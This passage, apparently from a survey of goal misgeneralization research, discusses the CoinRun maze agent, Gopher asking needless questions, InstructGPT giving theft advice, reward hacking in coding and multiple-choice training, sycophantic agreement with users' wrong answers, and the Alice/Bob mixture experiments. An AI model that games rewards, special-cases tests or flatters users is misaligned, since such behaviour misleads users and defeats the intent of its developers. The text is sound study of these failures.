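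The evidence from walls gives more support to the goal reading. In two mazes with the same straight-line distances, the mouse was far less likely to go to the cheese in the one with the longer route. It also navigated wall layouts it had never seen. The extra effect of straight-line distance would support the heuristic reading, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

A follow-up from July 2023, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many channels there correspond to a single direction, such as up or right. When the cheese was inside the training area, these channels favoured moves towards it, but when it was outside, they often favoured the route to the top right. According to the post, the mouse takes whichever route receives the larger total push. A commenter said this description matched shard theory,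 and the post's author agreed. But a network could also add up pushes to weigh the parts of a single goal, so the addition alone isn't evidence for a goal over context-dependent heuristics, or the reverse.

Several context-dependent tendencies describe this network better than one proxy goal does. One could keep a single goal by adding conditions, as in "reach the corner, or the cheese if it is close enough to both the fork and the corner", but with enough conditions the goal becomes another way of listing the heuristics. In the extreme case, every policy maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that avoids this trivial result by letting utility depend only on things other than the agent's actions, such as the states it reaches.

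The conclusion may not extend to the network trained with the cheese always in the corner square, which never had to look for it. Networks trained with the cheese in an area one or two squares across did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 area, so "go to the corner" remains a good description of their behavior.

### Whether the failure requires an inner goal

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, so the mouse's runs to an empty corner qualify whether or not its network contains a goal. But people also attribute goals to predict what a system will do, and for that purpose the mechanism matters. Someone who saw the mouse run to the corner in a few mazes and concluded that the corner was its goal would have mispredicted its behaviour in most mazes with a fork. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a similar problem with the yellow line, where an apparent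 preference for a colour came largely from the channel through which an agent detected the object. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic of the same agent fitted different proxy goals.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that mechanistic explanations have their own problems determining what counts as a goal. Orseau and colleagues already concede part of this by calling the result of their agent-and-device test a subjective probability, which changes with the agents and devices the observer chooses to compare. A measure that depends on the observer's choices can still be useful if it predicts behaviour in situations the observer has not seen.

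### Looking for a goal in a language model

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) examines a similar question in language models, which usually receive their goal in a prompt. It compares how well a model does on a task with how well it could do if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A model that measures blocks badly can therefore build a poor tower and still score 1. The comparison separates effort from ability, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of what the model could have done.

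In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's behaviour and examined its activations. They gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the map made no significant difference to its performance, so it wasn't relying on a preferred direction.

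Objects that looked useful did affect the model. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of episodes. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and three quarters of those went towards the key. In another test, it chose between two equally short routes and took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour resembles that of the key-collecting agent, except that nobody had trained this model on the grid task. The behaviour is also consistent with the model combining a goal from the prompt with a contextual heuristic from earlier training.

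To examine the activations, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal state. The best probes correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the cells and placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two cells from their true positions. Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against this decoded grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

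That figure needs some caution, because a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by luck. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one move is best, the share was 37%. If the model had chosen at random among the three wrong moves, up to a third could have matched. Overall, the decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did.

The probes also don't show whether the model uses the information they decode. In the mouse's network, changing one activation often changed the mouse's route. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in a single layer of GPT-OSS-20B with those from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different, the model's moves did not change. They changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

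## A language model that always asks a question first: a proxy goal learned from a prompt

A language model can learn a proxy goal from a prompt, without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues showed this in 2022 with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a text. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each prediction depends on the text so far, so a user can teach the model a task by writing a few solved examples above a new problem. This is *few-shot prompting*, and the model's learning from the examples is *in-context learning*. The model's weights stay fixed, so what it learns exists only in the activations it computes while processing the examples, and is lost when the user removes them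 from the text.

The examples in a prompt serve as training data and can likewise leave the task underspecified. Suppose every example turns two letters into four. The rule could be to add two letters or to double the number. For an input of three letters, the first rule gives five and the second gives six. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses a task of this kind, and another in which the answer could depend on whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or on whether the sentence starts with "The". Most of the examples in each prompt fit both rules, but one fits only the correct rule.

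Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of why that one example matters so much. Let A be the intended rule, B the proxy and D the examples. Then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If both rules predict every example equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, however many examples there are. The outcome depends entirely on the second factor, which here represents the model's inductive bias. Suppose this bias favours B by 20 to 1. Adding one example that is 99 times more probable under A than under B would change the odds to about 5 to 1 in favour of A. Real models may not follow Bayes' rule closely, but the calculation shows why ten more ambiguous examples can matter less than a single distinguishing one.

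*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this, using models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Some prompts contained examples that several rules could explain, and others contained examples that pointed more strongly to one rule. Both kinds of prompt used the same template, test questions and number of examples (two, four or eight). Both models were more accurate when the examples pointed more strongly to one rule, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. However, lower accuracy doesn't establish that a model competently followed a different rule, since it could have been guessing.

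### Ten dialogues with two unknowns

Gopher had to evaluate short expressions such as x + y − 3, asking the user for the values of any variables. The prompt began by describing a computer system that is excellent at arithmetic and can evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables". In this description, the computer asks for the values of those variables and gives the result when it knows them all.

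Ten example dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns with whole-number values from −9 to 9. In one, the user asks for q + f. The computer asks for q and is told 1, asks for f and is told 8, then answers 9.

The test expressions had between zero and three unknowns. In one dialogue with no unknowns, the user asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2. Gopher asked, "What's 6?" The user replied that it was 6, and Gopher correctly answered 8.

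At least three rules fit the ten examples. They differ in how many questions the model should ask when the number of unknowns changes:

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown, then answer (intended) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions, then answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for each unknown, but always ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gopher, in the published sample dialogues | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

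Gopher's questions match the third rule, so Shah and colleagues describe its proxy goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. This goal and the intended one lead to different behavior only on expressions with no unknowns, so Gopher would have seemed to have learned the intended goal if it had been tested only on expressions with one or three unknowns.

The experimenters planned this proxy. They looked for a task that required gathering information because they thought a model might come to value it for its own sake. Asking a question is an instrumental goal, like picking up a key before opening a chest. The experimenters recall that the idea worked immediately, whereas the game with monsters and shields had needed many adjustments.

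### What the experimenters measured

Shah and colleagues measured how likely Gopher was, at each turn of the dialogue, to continue with a question, beginning "What's", or with an answer, beginning "The answer is". They used 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. With N unknowns, an ideal model would ask questions in its first N turns and answer in the next one. A question is redundant if the model already has enough information to work out the result.

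Shah and colleagues plot the average probabilities and conclude that Gopher generalized correctly to one and three unknowns but asked redundant questions when there were none. In announcing the results, they wrote that the model "always" asks at least once, a stronger claim than the paper makes.

This measure tracks when the model asks and when it answers, but not whether its arithmetic is correct. The paper also includes three randomly sampled dialogues for each number of unknowns. Gopher gave the right result in all three dialogues with no unknowns, two of three with one unknown, two of three with two, and none with three. "Generalized correctly" therefore describes Gopher's questions better than its arithmetic. With three unknowns, it asked for everything it needed but got the sum wrong, which is a failure of capability. With no unknowns, it could do the sum but asked a needless question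 first. Twelve dialogues are too few to estimate how often either error occurs.

The 100 prompts contained different examples, so the result did not depend on a particular set of ten dialogues. But all of them were given to the same model, so the experiment didn't test whether another language model, or Gopher retrained with a different random seed, would have learned the same proxy.

### Instructions against examples

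Gopher's prompt was less ambiguous than CoinRun's training, in which nothing distinguished the coin from the end of the level. The prompt's ten examples fitted both goals, but its written instructions fitted only the intended one, because they covered expressions with no unknowns and limited the computer's questions to unknown variables. The examples also gave some evidence against asking about numbers. In the sample prompt that Shah and colleagues print, half the expressions include a number as well as two letters, as in 8 − j + k, and the computer never asks what the number is.

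Gopher therefore followed a pattern in the examples rather than an explicit statement of the task. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) examines this kind of conflict in classification. Its prompts contain labelled examples in which two features predict the label equally well. For instance, the negative examples might all be restaurant reviews, while the positive ones are about something else. The label the model gives to a positive restaurant review then shows whether it classifies by sentiment or by topic.

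Simple changes to the prompt often steered the models towards one feature, but some biases were hard to overcome. A model that had undergone *instruction tuning*, which is further training on following written instructions, kept classifying by sentiment when the instructions, and even unambiguous examples, favoured a superficial feature such as punctuation. People classifying reviews would usually welcome that bias, but it becomes a problem when the user wants the model to classify by punctuation.

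An obvious remedy for Gopher would be to include an example dialogue with no unknowns in the prompt. This would count as quick tuning under Shah and colleagues' definition, and it would test whether the model could answer directly. It probably could, because in the sample dialogues Gopher answered correctly after the user replied that 6 is 6, which gave it no new information.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Gopher experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The original result is best read as a demonstration from 2022 that examples in a prompt can produce a proxy goal. It doesn't show whether current models would make the same mistake.

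### Copying a pattern or pursuing a goal

One reader of the results found it awkward to say that a language model has goals, and thought that Gopher had merely matched a pattern badly while predicting the next token. The objection has some force, because Gopher had learned to predict text, and the computer's first reply was a question in all ten dialogues before the test problem. A person asked to guess the first reply in an eleventh dialogue might well guess a question too. "What's 6?" is a mistake in the task that the prompt describes, but it may not be a mistake as a prediction of text.

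Shah and colleagues' definition avoids part of this objection because it requires only that behaviour be consistent with a goal, whatever mechanism produces it. Gopher also did more than copy the form of the examples, which would have meant always asking two questions. It asked one question when the expression had one unknown and three when it had three. After being told that 6 was 6, it did not ask about the 2.

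Two contextual heuristics would produce the same dialogues, though: replying to a new expression with a question, and answering once every letter has a value. An experimenter could try to distinguish these from a goal of asking by writing the model's first reply, such as "Let me see", and letting it continue. A model that needed to ask something before answering should still ask, while one that had only learned to open with a question might go straight to the answer.

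The Gopher case meets the definition of goal misgeneralization, but the word "goal" adds little here. The CoinRun agent has to choose many moves well to reach its goal, while Gopher satisfies its supposed goal with a single sentence. The consequences are mild, since the user types one extra line and still gets the right result. The experiment is mainly useful because it separates an ability from a tendency in a language model. Gopher could do the simplest sums, but it asked an unnecessary question before doing them.

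### Stranger failures

The experimenters tried many other ideas that did not produce results good enough to publish. For example, they guessed that a language model that summarized news articles might learn that stating facts about the real world was important. They then asked it to summarize essays that contained no such facts, taken from the online forum LessWrong. If the model had learned this proxy goal, it should have made some facts up.

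The experimenters recall that the model sometimes invented facts, but that its behaviour was mostly just strange. They did not count this as goal misgeneralization because the model was not competently pursuing any goal they could identify. Someone who looked only for invented facts could easily have reported what looked like a convincing example.

The Gopher result is a success chosen from a larger number of attempts, including this failed one, so it doesn't show how often prompts lead to proxy goals. When a reader suggested that competent misgeneralization was not what usually happens in unfamiliar situations, one of the experimenters agreed for the systems of 2022, but expected this to change as systems became more capable. The experimenter added that language models in strange circumstances still seemed competent in some respects, but behaved too oddly for the team to attribute a simple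 goal to them.

A video prompt can also fail to convey the intended goal. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft and follows text or video instructions. When shown a video of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. The paper relates this to goal misgeneralization and suggests that the cause is the system's video encoding, which also helps the agent do something similar when the exact object is not available.

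*STEVE-1* also reports that such errors became less common with more training data. When asked to look up and punch a tree to get wood, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air. With more data, the agent first walked to a tree. But this improvement looks more like a gain in capability, because punching the air serves no obvious goal. The cow example is closer to goal misgeneralization, since the agent competently attacks an animal and only the choice of animal is wrong.

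### InstructGPT and the missing comparison

Goal misgeneralization is much harder to diagnose when researchers do not control the feedback, as with InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store, described above. Given the same question, GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, continued with a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. Tuning had made InstructGPT much better at answering questions, including this one, which its designers would not have wanted it to answer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites the case as a speculative example of goal misgeneralization on a larger scale.

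This example remains speculative because the raters were told to put helpfulness first and so may have preferred harmful advice. When Shah and colleagues asked InstructGPT's creators about this, one guessed that the ratings were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not.

To tell whether this is goal misgeneralization or specification gaming, the experimenters suggest asking whether the raters would have preferred the advice or a polite refusal. If they would have preferred the refusal, the feedback was right and the model generalized badly from it. If they would have preferred the advice, the model did what the feedback rewarded, which is specification gaming.

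Disagreement among the raters makes even this test hard to apply. Suppose 60% of them would have chosen the advice over a refusal. Training on their choices would then favour the advice, although a large minority would correctly have preferred the refusal. If only 40% would have chosen the advice, the feedback would favour refusing, and goal misgeneralization would be the better explanation. The raters may also never have compared the two, because they can judge a refusal only if someone shows them one. Shah and colleagues expect such cases to become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated, because it will be harder to analyse the feedback a system received and to work out what feedback it would have received for behaving differently.

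## Language models fine-tuned on tasks that fit two goals

Gopher learned its habit from a prompt, with no change to its weights. *Fine-tuning* changes a language model's weights by training it further on a narrower task. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers supply example responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

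Researchers can use either method to build a task that fits two goals. Because they choose the training data and the reward themselves, they avoid the uncertainty over what InstructGPT's raters had preferred.

### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school-level maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. A language model wrote the three wrong options to resemble common mistakes. They used 1,266 questions for training and 135 for testing. The correct answer's position varied in one version of the training set and was always option A in the other. The reward depended on choosing the correct option and using the required format, not on the reasoning.

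When the answer is always A, a model earns the same reward whether it solves the problem or chooses A without solving it, so none of the training questions is "distinguishing" in the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using three random seeds. They then tested the models on new questions with the correct answer in varied positions. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what a model would score by always choosing A. After training on varied positions, the same model chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% without the biased training.

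If A is correct in a quarter of the test questions, a model that chooses A 94% of the time can get at most about 31% right. Llama therefore seems to have been correct nearly every time it chose another letter.

The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama 3.1 8B was affected more than several smaller models. The order of training may have encouraged models to learn the proxy. They first had to answer with a single letter, then to give the letter before their reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. A model that can't solve a word problem without writing out the steps would have received more reward in the early stages by choosing A.

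### Correct reasoning, wrong letter

Despite the low scores, the models' written reasoning often shows that they had not forgotten how to do maths. In one question, juice box A costs $4, box B costs $5 more than A, and box C costs $7 more than A, and the model had to work out how much more C costs than B. Qwen2.5 3B correctly calculated prices of $9 and $11 and a difference of $2, which was option D, but then chose option A, which was 3.

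Mishra and colleagues call this *reasoning-answer decoupling* and measured it in two ways. One was an automatic check for responses in which the final number in the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong. The other was to have a language model judge whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. The table gives the share of all test questions on which each method found decoupling:

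| Model | Number check, trained on varied positions | Number check, trained on A only | Judge, trained on varied positions | Judge, trained on A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two methods disagree widely about Qwen2.5 3B. A model that always chose A would be wrong on about 75% of the questions, so the judge's figure implies that the great majority of Qwen2.5 3B's errors followed sound reasoning. The judge may overcount decoupling, since it found it in 11% of cases for a model trained on varied positions, where the number check found almost none. But even the number check shows that several models could still solve many of the problems they got wrong. The evidence is much weaker for the smallest model, Qwen2.5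 0.5B, for which the check found decoupling in only 5% of cases.

The models could still do maths, but they didn't need to do any to pursue the proxy. As with Gopher, a contextual heuristic (here, choosing A when a question offers lettered options) describes the behaviour at least as well as a goal does.

### Effects on other questions

The habit also appeared on questions outside mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer science, logic, management and chemistry. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A on 77% of them on average, compared with 27% after training in which the position of the correct answer varied. The test is too small to measure the effect precisely, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

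The researchers also asked the models to choose between killing people for money and honest work as a career. With killing as option A, the biased Qwen2.5 1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 attempts, compared with 4% for the original model. When the researchers swapped the two options, the biased model never chose killing. It was following the letter, although the first result alone would have looked like a corruption of its values.

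The researchers then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with the correct answer in varied positions. In Qwen2.5 3B, decoupling fell to almost nothing by either method. This quick recovery suggests that the model had kept the ability, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. Other models recovered less. With two of the three seeds, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the non-mathematical questions, and it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A. Testing only on mathematics could therefore overstate a model's recovery.

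### Whether this is reward hacking

*Reward hacking* usually means exploiting a flaw in the reward, as in specification gaming. The term fits this experiment poorly, because every answer that earned the reward for correctness was correct. A model that always chooses A loses that reward once the position of the correct answer varies, so the failure is goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' test. Mishra and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization in their abstract, and say that language model researchers call the broader family of failures reward hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists goal misgeneralization separately from badly specified goals.

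Shuffling the answers would fix the problem here, but correcting the reward would not. One could still defend the title by arguing that designers specify a task through their choice of questions as well as through the reward, so a test whose answer is always A is a faulty specification. But that argument would also make CoinRun a case of reward hacking, since its designers chose where to put the coin, and it would blur the useful practical distinction between faults in the reward and faults in the questions.

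Training on correct answers can, however, lead to reward hacking in the usual sense. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes coding problems in which a model can cheat by writing code that handles the test cases specially. The experimenters generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged cheating, but kept only 146 that did not cheat. They then fine-tuned models on these solutions without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more often afterwards. GPT-4.1, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less, but still more than it did when trained with the prompt left in.

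The reasoning that accompanied the honest solutions may explain the result. The model mentioned a test case in half of it and stated an intention to pass the tests in about a third. The training data therefore fit both solving the problem and trying to pass the tests, even though every final solution was honest. Some readers suspected that cheating solutions had slipped through the filter. The experimenters had checked many solutions by hand and removed two or three. Another reader suggested training on the solutions without the reasoning, which would test the explanation more directly.

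### A user who is always right

Agreeing with the user is another proxy that experimenters have found, and it is closer to what people might worry about in a chatbot. *Selective Generalization* introduced a dataset of problems about greatest common divisors. In later versions of the dataset, the user proposes a correct answer and the assistant confirms it. For example, the user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6. These data fit both the goal of checking the user's answer and the goal of agreeing with the user.

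Gemma 2B, a small model, learned to agree with wrong answers too, although no training example showed this behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reused the data and tested models on questions with no proposed answer, a correct one or a wrong one. The questions with no proposed answer test whether a model can do the calculation, which helps to distinguish agreeing with a mistake from being unable to spot it.

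*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tried to prevent the habit without adding examples of users making mistakes. During training, the experimenters added statements to the prompt, for example that the user was correct. Most of these made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers afterwards, while unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did little. A likely reason is that the statement already leads the model to agree, so training does less to make it more agreeable in general.

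Fine-tuning data can also carry an unwanted trait alongside the task. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right. If a trait accompanies the task in every example, the training signal does not indicate which one the developers wanted.

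Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a way to separate a trait from the task a model is fine-tuned on. They fine-tune the model once and find the strongest pattern in how its weights changed. They expect this pattern to reflect the trait, because the trait stays the same across examples while the task varies. They then fine-tune the original model again while blocking changes along that pattern. This more than halved the political drift and improved the financial advice. The method assumes that the trait changes the weights more strongly than any single part of the task does, so it may miss a subtle trait. A political slant is not a goal, though it can enter a model in the same way as a proxy goal.

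### Alice and Bob

In the experiments described so far, researchers made two goals coincide and observed what the model learned. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) instead first taught a model two ways of behaving, then used reinforcement learning to choose between them.

The questions came from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. Each began with a label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", which was the only difference between the two sets. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate two characters. Alice answered correctly on set A and refused on set B, while Bob did the reverse. Every response began with the character's name, so the researchers could see which policy the model was following. They used 375 questions to write 1,500 examples, one for each combination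 of question, character and label. After training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on set A only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The main experiment used Gemma 3 1B and five random seeds. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on set A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on set B. Before any of this training, the model had scored 0.65 on the same kind of question. When the researchers trained on set B instead, the model came to answer mostly as Bob, and its accuracy on set A fell to 0.

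The starting accuracy of 0.40 on set A is higher than the 0.30 or so expected if Alice gets about 60% of questions right and answers half the time. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the difference to always picking the model's most probable next token during testing, which exaggerates any slight preference for one character. In preliminary tests that sampled tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy on set A doubled as expected, from 0.30 to 0.60.

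### How training changes the mixture

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with a simple mathematical model. They treat the language model as a mixture of fixed policies, in which policy i has a share wᵢ. Training can change the shares but not the policies themselves. Each share depends on a score ηᵢ:

wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ).

If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, and the whole mixture earns R, each update changes the policy's score in proportion to

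wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

This is the same rule as in Geodesic's toy model, described above, but applied to whole policies instead of single actions. A policy's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less.

Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal shares, and that each gets 60% of questions right on their own set. On set A, Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0, so the average is 0.3. Alice's score rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls by 0.15. Alice's share is then 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or 57%. Repeating the calculation gives:

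| Updates | Alice's share | Accuracy on set A | Accuracy on set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 34% | 26% |
| 3 | 70% | 42% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 54% | 6% |
| 50 | 98% | 59% | 1% |

Bob can still answer 60% of the questions in set B at the end, but the model rarely answers as Bob. The researchers prove that with enough training, the share of each policy that earns less than the best one falls towards zero.

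They also prove that if two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts with the larger share increases its lead. Suppose the mixture also contained Carol, who answers correctly on both sets, as the designers would want. Alice and Bob each start with a 40% share, and Carol starts with 20%. On set A, Alice and Carol both earn 0.6, and the average is 0.36. Alice's score rises by 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096, but Carol's rises by only 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048. Training therefore increases Alice's lead over Carol, although Carol does equally well on set A and much better on set B. With a different kind of update, called the natural gradient, Alice would instead stay exactly twice as common as Carol.

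### Other versions of the experiment

The result also held for a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, which went from 46% to 92% on set A and from 44% to 0 on set B. Models from the Qwen and Llama families followed the same pattern. The effect also appeared without the labels. In one version, Barzdukas and colleagues removed them and used science questions as one set and reading-comprehension questions as the other. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34%, while accuracy on the science questions fell from 37% to 0.

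In another version, the characters answered questions from the other set with the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Accuracy on set B fell from 0.40 to 0.15. Giving the next letter is closer to competent pursuit of a wrong goal than refusing is, because a model must work out the right answer to do it reliably.

In an experiment without named characters, researchers taught a model to answer questions from set A when it reasoned in English and questions from set B when it reasoned in Chinese, and to refuse otherwise. Rewarding correct answers on set B raised the share of Chinese reasoning on set A from 40% to 95%, although the reward did not depend on language. Accuracy on set A fell from 55% to 11%.

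Two versions of the experiment used more policies. The first had six sets of questions and twenty policies, each of which answered questions from a different group of three sets. After training on three sets, the model followed the policy that answered questions from exactly those three and stopped answering questions from the others. The second version labelled questions with years, and each policy refused questions dated after a cut-off year. The researchers trained the model on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026. Each round made it favour the policy with the next cut-off, but its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at 0.

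### Proxies that training finds and proxies installed beforehand

The answer-position experiment provides a different kind of evidence from the Alice and Bob experiment. Mishra and colleagues made the correct answer coincide with option A, but they did not teach the models to choose A regardless of the question. That habit emerged during reinforcement learning, and it might not have. The larger Qwen models mostly didn't acquire it, so the experiment also provides some evidence about which models are susceptible.

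Barzdukas and colleagues built the failure into the model before reinforcement learning began. The mixture contained no policy that answered on both sets, so training could not select the intended behaviour. Once Alice dominated the mixture, the model was bound to refuse on set B. The experiment is weak evidence that training would produce a policy like Alice by itself. It is better evidence about how training affects tendencies a model already has, since the researchers rewarded only correct answers and training still strengthened everything else Alice did.

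Barzdukas and colleagues call their construction deliberately simple and say that it may not closely resemble natural failures. They present it as proof that a model can succeed in training and still generalize poorly. They also found it hard to combine the more realistic variations in a single experiment.

Giving a model a tendency before fine-tuning can also help it generalize as intended. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Before this fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values.

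The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. These results are averages over four random seeds. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the corresponding values less strongly. The conversations therefore strengthened a value they could not have specified by themselves, much as rewarding correct answers on set A strengthened Alice's refusals on set B. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* reports adapting the method to a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and finding that fine-tuning on conversations was also effective in unfamiliar situations.

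## How to design an experiment that leaves the goal open

These experiments range from a platform game to multiple-choice arithmetic, but they follow much the same procedure. The experimenters specify the intended goal and a proxy goal, set up training so that both lead to the same behavior, and choose a change that makes them lead to different behavior. They then decide how to classify the agent's possible behaviors and run the test. A poor choice at any step can make another kind of failure look like goal misgeneralization, or hide a real case.

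### Choosing a rival goal

It helps to write both goals as scoring rules, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did for the cheese and the corner, so that experimenters can score the same run on both. A vaguer alternative, such as "the agent likes corners", would fit almost anything the mouse did near a corner.

An experiment can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in every situation. Langosco and colleagues take this point from work by Amin and Singh (2016) on inferring rewards from behaviour. For example, an agent that values a coin at 10 points and one that values it at 20 will make the same choices in every CoinRun level. Experimenters therefore need to choose goals that lead to different behaviour in some situation they can create.

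### Keeping the reward correct

In training, pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy must earn equal or similar reward. Experimenters usually arrange this by holding something constant, such as the position of the coin, the ratio of keys to chests, the length of an episode or the letter of the correct answer. Every reward must also be correct, meaning that the designers would not want to change it. Otherwise, a later failure could be specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization.

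Mishra and colleagues used two training sets that differed only in the order of the answer options, so a consistent difference between models trained on them must come from that order. They point out that someone who checked the biased set one question at a time would find nothing wrong with it.

Experimenters also have to decide how closely the two goals should agree. If they agree perfectly, the failure is easier to produce, but Hubinger could object that the result should surprise nobody. If they agree imperfectly, the experiment can measure how much contrary evidence an agent can see and still learn the proxy. For that reason, the most informative maze results come from varying the region where the cheese appears or the share of levels in which the two goals differ.

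### Choosing the shift

The change between training and testing should separate the goals but leave the agent's skills usable. Moving the coin does this, because the agent still has to run and jump in the same way. Turning the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down is unsuitable because the agent can no longer find its way around, whatever its goal.

Changing one thing at a time avoids the uncertainty in jbkjr and Langosco's CoinRun test, which changed the graphics as well as the coin's position. Shah and colleagues also changed two things in the sphere world. They replaced the expert partner with a misleading one, and they stopped partners from vanishing partway through an episode. But they also tested the agent with an expert that stayed for the whole episode, and the agent did well, so the partner's longer presence can't explain why it failed with the misleading one.

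The test also needs a right answer. When an agent chooses between a red line and a yellow gem, neither choice is correct unless the designers have said what they want.

### Deciding in advance what counts

A CoinRun agent can get the coin, reach the end without it, or do neither because it dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues counted missed coins in levels with scattered coins, but counted deaths and stuck agents in the training levels. The two counts therefore come from different settings, and an agent might die more often in one than in the other. Counting every outcome in the same test episodes avoids this problem. Brown and Young did this by recording how often an agent reached neither object in each pair.

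Experimenters also need to choose the measure of competence carefully. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used average episode length, but warn that it can mislead. Suppose an agent reaches an object in 4 steps in 60% of levels and gets stuck in the rest until the game stops at 500 steps. Its mean of about 202 steps looks worse than the 96 steps of an agent moving at random, while its median of 4 steps looks perfect. Experimenters should look at the whole distribution to see that the agent is fully capable in most levels and helpless in the others. Such agents were rare, according to Ramanauskas and Şimşek.

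Experimenters should settle these categories before they see the results, because it is easy to find a goal that fits odd behaviour afterwards. The language model sometimes invented facts in its summaries, but its testers did not assign it a goal afterwards to explain this.

### Three criteria for a convincing case

Shah and colleagues chose their examples by three criteria, which also work as a checklist for other people's results:

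- *Misgeneralization*: the model behaves well in training and then badly in the new setting, without any further training there.
- *Robust capabilities*: the model has clear abilities that it visibly keeps in the new setting.
- *Attributable goal*: there is some non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible in the new setting.

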